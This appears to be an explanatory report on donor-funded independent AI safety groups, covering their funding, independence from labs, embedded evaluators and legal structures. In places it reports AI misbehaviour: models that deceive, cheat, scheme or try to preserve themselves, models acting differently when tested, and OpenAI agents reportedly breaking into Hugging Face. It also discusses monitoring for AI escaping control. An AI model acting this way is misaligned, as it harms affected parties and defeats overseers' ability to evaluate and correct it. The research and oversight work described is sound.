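# Donor-funded independent AI research groups: how they form, recruit, share their work and affect one another

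## What these groups are and where they came from

An independent AI research group is a research organisation outside the AI companies that sets its own research agenda and gets most of its money from donations. Researchers founded several in 2025 and 2026, including LawZero in Montreal, Resolution in Berkeley and the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Many do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Others promote audits of AI companies, publish training methods or study how institutions cope with AI. Foundations and wealthy donors fund these groups through grants, which are for an agreed purpose, sometimes carry conditions and give the funder no share of any profits.

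An independent group differs from a venture-funded startup in that its funders get no share of profits. In November 2026 two Stanford professors, Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, launched Noeri, a company that works on self-improving AI, with $110 million from backers including Menlo and Nvidia, as Dina reported in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (2026). Resolution had started that summer on a grant with a base of $108 million. The sums are similar, and both groups were founded by well-known scientists. But Noeri's investors hold a stake that they hope will grow in value, so its researchers eventually have to build something people will buy. Resolution's funder, the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, has no such stake. The word "startup" doesn't reliably distinguish the two kinds of organisation. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, announced Resolution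 under a headline about a "new safety startup" and two lines later described it as a nonprofit.

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. All three employ alignment researchers, who have closer access to these models than outsiders can get, but the company decides what they work on and what they may publish. At a government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), taxes pay the salaries and the government sets the remit.

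University labs are harder to tell apart from independent groups. A professor also chooses the research questions and may well depend on grants from the same foundations. But a professor works for a university, which also expects teaching, supervision of doctoral students and peer-reviewed papers. Some founders want to avoid at least some of these demands. The Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced in September 2026 that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which will skip academic peer review to publish ideas as quickly as possible, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*.

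### From OpenAI to EleutherAI

Until the mid-2010s, leading AI research was cheap enough for a donor to fund. Stella Biderman, who runs the nonprofit EleutherAI, recalls celebrated papers whose models were trained on a laptop left running at a conference. Her recollection appears in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), which is also the source for most of the figures below. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) as a nonprofit in 2014. A year later, Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded largely by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, began funding research on the promise and dangers of AI, with grants that ran to tens of millions of dollars.

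OpenAI also began as a nonprofit, in 2015, and at the time it was an independent group by the definition above. Donors gave it about $137 million over its first four years, roughly a third of that from Elon Musk. Its charitable mission helped with hiring. Co-founder Greg Brockman offered jobs to ten leading researchers at a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted.

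In 2019, OpenAI's leaders restructured it from a donor-funded group into a "capped-profit" company, in which investors could earn returns up to a limit, under the control of the nonprofit's board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, argued that advanced research needed money the old structure could not raise. The Chronicle's figures mostly support his argument, at least for groups that wanted to stay at the front of the field. Training the language model GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, so OpenAI's four years of donations would have covered about thirty such runs. By early 2025, OpenAI was spending more than $100 million to train its latest model, and one estimate put the cost of training Google's Gemini at $191 million, more than all those donations combined.

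Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, set the company up in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, without first forming a nonprofit. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. Unlike a charity, it can sell shares, and its directors have to weigh the purpose against the shareholders' interest. This gave philanthropic funders an unusual new way to seek influence over a leading AI organisation. In 2015 they could do so by donating, but in 2024 the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic venture of eBay's founder, bought a stake in Anthropic with the explicit goal of keeping the company to its ethical commitments. Some founders use both legal forms at once. Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Andy Konwinski put $100 million of his own money into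 the Laude Institute, a nonprofit with a public benefit corporation that funds computer science research.

EleutherAI began as a hobby and became a charity. OpenAI had released GPT-3 without its source code, and Biderman, by her own account, was alarmed that the people who developed a model would also control who could study it. She and other members of a channel on the chat service Discord set out to build an open alternative. They turned the project into a nonprofit in early 2023, and two years later its annual budget was still under $3 million. A prominent venture capitalist then promised to raise $100 million if EleutherAI's leaders would give up its status as a US charity, but Biderman declined. Foundations were still wary, and often asked her how they could know that EleutherAI wouldn't "pull an OpenAI".

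The definition requires most of a group's money to come from donations but doesn't restrict who the donors are, so that it covers groups like EleutherAI. EleutherAI received grants from two AI companies, Hugging Face and Stability AI, as well as from Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Network.

Cost explains most of philanthropy's retreat from large-scale AI, though probably not all of it. Donors still fund other work in the field. Ai2 had funding comparable to OpenAI's early on, remained a nonprofit and kept releasing open models, but its staff chose to leave some work to companies. Ted Schmitt, a senior director there, told the Chronicle that companies have the money and business models for some kinds of work, and that a nonprofit should look for the gaps they will not fill, such as ethics, safety and access for poorer countries. Biderman's group came to a similar view and stopped pursuing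 the largest models. It now studies how AI systems make decisions and maintains widely used training datasets.

The space that remained may be getting smaller. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and post-training then turns it into a useful assistant or agent. Nathan Lambert led post-training for Ai2's Olmo models and now directs a new nonprofit called Trillium Labs. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) warned that complete post-training at the frontier is moving out of reach for lack of resources, much as pretraining did around the beginning of 2023. He thinks the problem is solvable with a lot of funding and commitment.

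### The groups of 2025 and 2026

Most of the newer groups avoid that expense by not building large models. Resolution, for instance, has ruled out large training runs and will spend its computing budget on small and medium experiments and on using AI models to help with the reasoning.

LawZero is the oldest of them. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, launched it in June 2025. He wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that he did so because of growing evidence that frontier models deceive, cheat and try to preserve themselves. His team wants to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that reasons openly in probabilities and does not act on its own. Its first application is a guardrail for AI agents, according to The Star's *AI pioneer launches research group to help build safer agents* (2025). The idea is appealing because a system without goals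 has less reason to mislead people who use it to assess a system that has them.

Resolution came a year later. Its founders belonged to AISI's alignment team and to Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to the way neural networks learn. They launched it as Sequent and changed the name within two weeks, because, as Irving explained, a friend and former colleague had started a company called Sequent about a month before. (Geoffrey Irving was AISI's chief scientist and leads the new group.)

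Resolution's founders complain that frontier labs' alignment methods work but give little insight into whether or when they will fail. Researchers can watch a model behave well in training and in tests, but not in every long and complicated task it will later carry out, so Resolution is looking for principled reasons to think the good behaviour will carry over. One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if it runs long enough on enough data. Theorists have such guarantees for some algorithms that learn by trial and reward but none for neural networks, and the founders do not expect to supply one. They plan to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. One candidate method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each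 other before a judge. The founders note that debate may have a safe stable outcome in theory that practical training never reaches.

RESI's founders share the dissatisfaction with testing but come to it from cryptography. Shafi Goldwasser, a co-inventor of zero-knowledge proofs, and Vinod Vaikuntanathan are both cryptographers at MIT, and Adam Tauman Kalai left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start the institute with them. They point out that for a long time people invented ciphers, broke them and patched them, until researchers wrote down exact definitions of security and built schemes that met them under explicit mathematical assumptions. RESI is a bet that researchers can do the same for the safety of superintelligent systems. The analogy is inspiring but a little optimistic, because secrecy is a narrower thing to define than the good conduct of a general-purpose machine, and nobody yet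 has a definition of the latter that would support a proof. But the founders count writing the definitions as part of the job, and they would also count an impossibility result as progress.

The donation page *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI)* names the Edward Charles Foundation as RESI's host. This makes the foundation a fiscal sponsor, which is an established charity that receives donations and employs staff for a project with no legal entity of its own. This arrangement lets founders accept money and begin work before they have set up their own charity.

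Other groups focus less on proofs. Rishub Jain, who left Google DeepMind in May 2026, and Joshua Jacob, also formerly of Google, are setting up Sampura Research to build a "judge" that spots unsafe behaviour in AI models. The judge would combine AI and human reviewers, and might call in a person when the AI reviewer's confidence is low. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes outside audits of frontier labs. Trillium Labs works on what Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, calls the open science of frontier AI.

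STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, is further still from alignment research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) treat alignment as one defence among many and think that society's resilience is the neglected one. They expect the pace of change to depend more on institutions than on AI's capabilities. For example, they ask how drug trials could become faster once AI has sped up drug discovery.

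STABL's founders also disagree with Resolution about what AI agents can currently do. Resolution plans to rely heavily on agents to do alignment research. STABL's founders have been testing whether agents can do open-ended AI research, and in their first results expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. Resolution's founders narrow the disagreement by conceding that models lack the research judgement of the best people and planning to supply that judgement themselves. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat the tests because models improve quickly.

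| Group | Launch | Where the founders came from | Money and funders | People | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero | 3 June 2025 | Mila, the Quebec AI institute (Yoshua Bengio) | Nearly $30m from donors including Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute | About 15 researchers at launch | Build AI that reasons without acting, as a check on AI agents |
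| AVERI | January 2026 | OpenAI, earlier (Miles Brundage) | About $7.5m at launch, towards a goal of $13m | — | Make outside audits of frontier labs normal |
| Resolution (launched as Sequent) | June 2026 | AISI; Timaeus | $160m from Coefficient Giving, $52m of it conditional | 40 to 80 planned within two years | Find principled grounds for confidence in alignment |
| Sampura Research | 2026 | Google DeepMind and Google | $6.5m raised and $4.2m pledged; Coefficient Giving is a funder | Two founders | Combine human and AI oversight of models |
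| RESI | 2026 | MIT; OpenAI | Donations through the Edward Charles Foundation | Three founders | Define safety exactly and design systems that meet the definition |
| Trillium Labs | 2026 | Ai2 (Nathan Lambert) | — | — | Open science of frontier AI |
| STABL | 10 November 2026 | Princeton; Stanford | — | Three founders | Measure AI's progress and effects, and strengthen institutions |

Only some of these groups grew out of resignations from frontier labs. Such resignations led to Sampura and brought RESI one of its founders. Brundage had also left OpenAI, but more than a year before AVERI opened. The founders of the other four groups came from universities, a government institute and older nonprofits, and some gave up secure posts. Bengio planned to step down as Mila's scientific director, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*. Daniel Murfet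 of Resolution had earlier left a tenured post in pure mathematics to join Timaeus. Seven groups are a small sample, though Tsimerman's institute in Toronto fits the same pattern. The two kinds of founder also overlap, since Irving had worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind before he went into government.

The groups differ just as much in size. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) put LawZero's staff at 15 researchers, several times more than a pair of founders with a first grant. Resolution's two-year hiring plan goes up to 80 people, but its launch post lists a founding team of seven, so for now the groups differ more in money than in staff. Resolution's $160 million grant was Coefficient Giving's largest for technical AI safety to date, and around four times what Musk gave OpenAI in its nonprofit days, as Pirate Wires (2026) reported. If Resolution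 meets the conditions and receives the full amount, it will exceed everything that donors gave OpenAI in its first four years.

Much of the money in the table also comes from one funder, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It helped launch LawZero, Sampura and Resolution, and is Resolution's only funder so far.

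## What independence means, and what it costs

A group outside the AI companies doesn't answer to a lab's managers, but it may still depend on labs for money, for models to study or for permission to publish. Independence has four parts, each a matter of degree. A group is independent in money if it could continue its work without serious damage after any one lab, or any one person whose fortune depends on a lab, withdrew support. It is independent in agenda if its own leaders decide which questions to study and which to drop. It is independent in publication if no outsider can block, edit or delay its findings, and in access if it can examine the AI systems it studies without a lab's permission.

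A group can have one kind of independence without another. EleutherAI took grants from two AI companies, but it has released its own models and needs nobody's permission to study them. Resolution chooses its own questions and plans to publish openly, but it can use the most capable models only on the labs' terms. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, is taking no payment from OpenAI for an assessment inside the company. But OpenAI must approve the staff, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

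Independence of access is the hardest to get. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) drew on interviews with 14 experts to work out how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control. They recommend some sources that don't require labs' cooperation, such as conversations that users post online and public records of internet infrastructure, but they acknowledge that many of the most informative records, such as labs' internal logs, are private.

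### The case for working outside a lab

Resolution's founders could have joined a lab, which they say would have given them models, security and a view of how the company trains its systems. In their launch post, they give two reasons for staying out. The first is that "we might need to yell". They will try to make alignment work, but they will also look for evidence that it is harder than people hope, and if they find only obstacles, they expect it to be easier to speak out from outside a lab. The second is that they think most safety research at labs has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. A lab may promise a new recruit freedom to try something different, but urgent work on the next model tends to take priority.

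Miles Brundage, who later founded AVERI, gave overlapping reasons when he left OpenAI in October 2024. He had advised the company on how ready it and the world were for very advanced AI. He accepted that a company needs some limits on what its researchers publish, but wrote that the limits had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased, and thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. His point about bias goes further than Resolution's point about yelling, because people may not believe an employee even when that employee is free to speak.

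Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some safety research will turn up bad news that a lab would rather play down or keep private.
2. Outsiders can publish bad news more freely than employees can, and readers have more reason to believe them.
3. Labs pull their safety researchers towards a few urgent, empirical projects.
4. Some of the projects that labs neglect could matter a great deal, and researchers can do them without a lab's resources.

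If all four premises hold, some researchers, though not necessarily all, would do more good outside a lab. Resolution's founders themselves think that people with close access to frontier models should tackle some problems from within the labs.

Recent events at OpenAI lend some support to the premise about free speech. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. Afterwards they said they feared the company was retreating from a promise to give outside evaluators deep access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The firings may have had other causes, but once fired, the employees could criticise OpenAI without risking their jobs.

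An outsider who is free to say anything may still not know much. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, had read a private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was only just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR could not have made that suggestion without access to the private version.

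Insiders can also act on what they find, by changing how a company trains a model or by arguing against its release. OpenAI's leaders write in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that safety work should be "tightly integrated with model building and deployment". Resolution's founders concede that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how companies train frontier models. Irving's own career is an awkward example for them, because he helped establish reinforcement learning from human feedback while at OpenAI and DeepMind. This method, now the main alignment technique, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI was still a nonprofit for part of that time, so his career doesn't quite favour companies over charities, but it does favour working where people build the models.

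OpenAI largely agrees with critics who say labs' safety research is narrow. In announcing a grant for outside alignment research, it wrote that labs have no comparative advantage in many useful kinds of inquiry, and that the field needs theoretical and exploratory work that may not fit any one organisation's plans. The disagreement is over whether labs are wrong to focus so narrowly. If superintelligence is only a few years away, fixing problems in the models that companies are about to release might be the best use of a safety researcher's time. Resolution's founders worry about the same pressure inside their own organisation. They plan to resist it by making varied research bets part of its culture from the start and by supporting other independent groups.

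The weakest premise seems to be that neglected projects don't need a lab's resources. Mathematicians can prove theorems anywhere, but Resolution hopes to get most of its results by having AI models do much of the research, and the best of those models belong to the labs. Its founders expect some frontier models to stay off the open market for long periods. A lab might then refuse to share them with a group that hadn't invested heavily in security, or might be unable to share them because someone else also helps decide who gets access. A group that stayed outside the labs to choose its own research may therefore be unable to do that research without the labs' models.

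Independence can also make hiring harder. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, posting as elizabethbarnes, explained that labs' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model. To check those arguments, METR needs people who might otherwise work at a lab, so it has to compete with labs to hire them.

On balance, the case for working outside AI companies is good for theory and for criticism based on public evidence, but much weaker for anyone who wants to know what happens during training.

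### Outsiders embedded in labs

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded assessors, who work inside a lab on its internal systems but are employees of an outside organisation. The arrangement is meant to give them an insider's access while leaving them as free to publish as an outsider.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, described the problems with this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A dangerous model could do harm inside the company long before its release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Apollo's main example is the attack of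 July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that the causes arose too early in development for any test of a finished model to have caught them.

Some companies had already given METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In return, METR could disclose only the non-public facts they approved. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and committed the company to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI.

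Anthropic moved first, in October, when it gave six METR employees company equipment, desks in its offices and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

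OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. The general terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allow OpenAI to redact confidential information and request delays to publication. The individual agreements differ a lot. METR, for instance, will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and will be able to test checkpoints, the copies of a model that engineers save during training.

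| Assessor | What it can see | What the lab controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what belongs in them; no veto |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, test records and monitoring records from one very large training run | Can redact confidential information and request delays |
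| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and test results, over four months | Can request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; can decline to confirm what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, over six weeks | Approves staff and any further access; can request redactions; no publication on internal-only models |
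| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Can redact confidential information and request delays; OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Goodfire is the exception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks its work closely resembles contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. This at least suggests that Goodfire's owners value staying separate.

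Critics complain that OpenAI's terms give assessors far less access than employees have. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Von Arx thinks talking to employees matters because they point out things that outsiders have overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz gives the company credit for acting voluntarily, but he also sees a retreat from Altman's promise.

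Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Two METR publications give an early idea of how redaction works in practice. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted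 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the October review was light and relied on a single internal report. Still, it suggests that a veto matters less than it seems when an assessor has seen few secrets, and that redaction matters more as access improves. Labs are most willing to show outsiders commercially sensitive work if they can prevent its publication.

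Readers of the November assessment therefore have to take a good deal on trust. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is more than most confidential reviews offer. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to such opaque judgements. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and argues that the field can't develop safety standards without evidence that everyone can examine. Financial auditors can work in private because accountants broadly agree on what sound accounts look like, but assessors of AI risk don't yet have a similar agreement.

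Transluce negotiated a partial remedy. Its complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes over access or redactions to the same committee. People who oversee the company's managers will therefore see the full findings, but the public still won't.

Anthropic likens METR's team to resident bank examiners. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, because bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't opt out of them, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's discretion. Gyges also doubts that an organisation with about 35 employees can keep track of a company with thousands. Gyges is right about authority, since METR can publish a warning but can't order anyone to act on it. The argument about staff numbers is less persuasive, because assessors can learn a lot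 from a few well-chosen records, as the figure of 1.97 shows. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

### Donors who own shares in labs

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks that evaluators hold none of its shares and not depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions cover direct ties, but funders of independent research often have their own ties to AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, both invested early in Anthropic and helped fund LawZero. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also helped fund LawZero. Schmidt's fortune comes largely from the company that owns Google DeepMind.

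Some critics argue that relying on such donors recreates the dependence a group avoids by refusing a lab's money. METR's policy has been to take no payment from labs for evaluations, but Gyges argues that money linked to a lab reached it indirectly. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and the programme gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits this is impossible to prove. METR also accepts free use of labs' models for research, which Gyges values in the millions, and shares a building with some lab staff, as METR has disclosed.

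Bass (2026), in a post calling for a congressional investigation, makes the broader accusation that METR and many similar groups can't do Anthropic real harm without putting their own funding at risk. By his figures, Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, holds more than $7.7 billion in Anthropic stock, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier, and this is most of its portfolio. If Anthropic fails, he reasons, there will be less money to fund these groups.

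An invented example shows how strong that incentive might be. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, 60% of it in one lab's shares, and gives away 5% of its assets each year, or $500 million. An evaluator receives $5 million of this, then publishes a report that lowers the lab's share price by 1%. The foundation loses $60 million on paper, and its yearly giving falls by $3 million. If it cuts every grant by the same percentage, the evaluator loses $30,000.

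That is a weak reason to bury a finding. The foundation has a stronger one, because it has lost $60 million and also decides whose grant to renew. So if money from shareholders distorts research, it probably does so more by influencing which groups get funded than by making evaluators soften their reports. A group whose whole purpose was to shut Anthropic down might never get a grant. This sort of bias is hard to detect or disprove, because nobody sees the research that an unfunded group would have done.

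METR's record since then counts somewhat against the critics. Its November assessment alarmed many people in the field, NPR reported, and led some to call for new regulation of AI systems that help to build their successors. Bass also argues that alarm about AI helps Anthropic by creating hype and preparing the ground for rules that would favour it. But if gentle and frightening reports both count as signs of dependence, no report could count as evidence of independence. A fairer test would be whether METR is as hard on Anthropic as on rival labs. Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents after the Hugging Face attack. But that investigation is little help in judging independence from Anthropic, in which Moskovitz invested, because OpenAI is Anthropic's competitor.

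The usual defence is to have several funders. METR's donors include The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AISI, so it would probably survive the loss of any one of them. The RAND money also looks less decisive next to the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR reported raising in six months of 2026. But having several funders protects a group only if their fortunes don't rise and fall together, so it makes more sense to count the sources of the donors' wealth than the donors themselves. METR's donors also include Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Tallinn's giving.

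METR has also tightened its rules on individual donors. In an earlier post, elizabethbarnes wrote that it was open to donations from lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It now refuses all donations made or directed by frontier lab employees. The stricter rule is easier for outsiders to check, but it may cost METR a lot of money.

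Unconditional grants help in a different way, because once a funder has paid the money, it can't use that grant to punish an unwelcome result. The group may still hope for another grant, so the protection is strongest when the money lasts for several years.

Publishing the terms of a gift lets outsiders judge the risk to independence. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, an alignment research fund created by AISI, which was roughly a fifth of the fund's total of more than £27 million. OpenAI stated that its money would not influence the selection process and would pay for more of the proposals that experts had already vetted. This is a good safeguard for that round, since OpenAI had no chance to pick friendly projects. It is less reassuring about later rounds, when the fund's managers might want OpenAI to give again.

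Much more money of this kind may be coming. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects wealth from AI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compares to four or five Gates Foundations. Stan (2026) notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares on the stock market, which would make it much easier for early investors and employees to turn their shares into grants. Stan describes independent scrutiny of frontier AI as becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning its budget would rise and fall with the labs' share prices.

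In the invented example, if the lab's share price halved, the foundation would give 30% less and the evaluator would lose $1.5 million a year. The lab would probably cut its own spending at the same time, perhaps including safety research, so safety work could shrink both inside and outside the company. Bollinger and colleagues call sustained funding from outside the industry the most valuable structural step available, and think philanthropy could pay for independent monitoring now. That money would count as coming from outside the industry only if donors sold most of their shares in the labs and invested the proceeds elsewhere.

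## How a group is financed and organised

Sampura Research grew out of a 2024 paper in which its founder, Rishub Jain, and others at Google DeepMind found that people and AI systems together were better at spotting weaknesses in models than AI systems alone. The modest advantage discouraged some of the team, but Jain thought they had barely started, so he left the team and continued the work in his spare time, paying for some of the computing himself. He later asked Coefficient Giving for a small grant to cover research expenses, and its staff encouraged him to propose a more ambitious plan. He and Joshua Jacob eventually raised about $11 million, according to their announcement, *Sampura Research*, and began hiring their first technical staff in London.

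Resolution's founders could move faster because they came from two working teams and already had a detailed agenda. Their $160 million grant was confirmed six weeks after their first conversation with Coefficient Giving, according to Resolution's announcement of the grant.

Even with an agenda and a funder, a founder needs an organisation that can legally receive the money, sign a lease and employ people. RESI uses its fiscal sponsor for this, and LawZero started inside Mila. The group also needs an office, usually near the people it wants to hire or influence. In May 2026, Apollo Research had three people in a new San Francisco office and wanted more than ten by the end of the year (*Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). It was also about to open an office in Washington because the US government had become more interested in its work.

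Resolution will pay to use AI models by the token (a short piece of text) and will use GPUs, the processors that run AI, for its own experiments. Paying by the token requires no hardware, but the seller can raise the price or withdraw the model. LawZero wants more control and is setting up dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada with two data centre companies, Hypertec and 5C.

Security is easy to leave out of a first budget. A group that studies only open models can probably manage with ordinary precautions, but one that wants access to a lab's unreleased models will need much more. Secure machines and the specialists who maintain them cost about the same for ten researchers as for forty, so they take up a larger share of a small group's budget.

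### What each legal form permits

Fiscal sponsorship is usually the quickest way to start. Apollo Research began as a project of Rethink Priorities, a research charity. According to Apollo's donation page, donors paid Rethink Priorities and emailed to say the money was for Apollo, and the charity passed on all of it. American donors could therefore claim a tax deduction even though Apollo had no charitable status.

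The sponsor also did much of the work of starting a group. Impala Digital's *Rethink Priorities* gives figures for that organisation's team supporting outside projects from July 2022. The team brought 71 people onto the projects' staff, including 42 it recruited, and handled 20 applications for British and American visas. At the end of 2023 it had the equivalent of only five full-time staff. Founders couldn't count on support, since the team received 71 expressions of interest and supported 12 projects.

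The arrangement has drawbacks even when the sponsor takes no cut of donations. The sponsor is the legal employer and is responsible for how the project spends its money, so it can refuse a contract or a hire that the founders want. The project also cannot raise money by selling shares.

A group with its own charity has its own board and deals with funders directly. In the United States it has to apply to the tax authority for recognition, which can take many months. It may charge for its work, but it has no owners and can't pay out profits. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, also began under Rethink Priorities and is now an independent nonprofit. It sells some research to companies and governments, charging at least as much as industry consultants do, and spends any profit on its public work.

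A public benefit corporation can sell shares to investors and give shares to staff, which makes it easier to raise a lot of money and to compete with other companies for engineers. It can still accept grants, but donors can't claim a tax deduction for gifts to a company, and American private foundations have to supervise a grant to a company more closely than one to a public charity.

### Apollo's conversion

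In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation. Apollo Research (2026) wrote that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would find it hard to meet that demand at scale. It also thought that safety tools were drastically behind what was needed, and that frontier AI safety would become a large market it could help shape.

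Raising capital was a better reason for Apollo to convert than demand alone, since a charity can also charge for its services, as Epoch does. Apollo wanted to build a product, and investors will pay for that long before customers do. The product, Watcher, monitors AI coding agents, blocks some of their undesirable actions and keeps a record for engineers to study. The venture firm 50Y led the first investment round, and investors offered more than Apollo needed.

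Apollo's new company couldn't simply take the nonprofit's research, because a charity's assets must keep serving a charitable purpose. The company hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted and paid the nonprofit that amount. The nonprofit will spend its remaining money on work within its mission, such as building up the field of AI evaluation.

Foundations had asked EleutherAI whether it would "pull an OpenAI", and a donor to Apollo might have had the same worry. Apollo responds that it had said publicly since 2023 that it might become a company. It also reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. These seats are a real but limited safeguard, because mission directors hold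 one of the board's three seats now and would hold only two on a board of six.

The conversion also creates a conflict of interest that Apollo didn't have when it was donor-funded. Apollo wants to sell first to companies that lead in building or using AI agents, and it evaluates the models of some frontier labs. If one of those labs bought Watcher, Apollo could lose a customer by evaluating that lab's models harshly. Philanthropy will continue to fund some of Apollo's research and governance work, which should help, but Apollo is no longer clearly a donor-funded group.

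Luthien, a smaller group that works on products for coding agents, made the same change for more practical reasons. It had joined a startup programme that accepts only for-profit companies, it found grants too slow for its market, and it was still waiting for the tax authority to decide on its charitable status. A fiscal sponsor could have solved only the last of these problems.

### How grants are built

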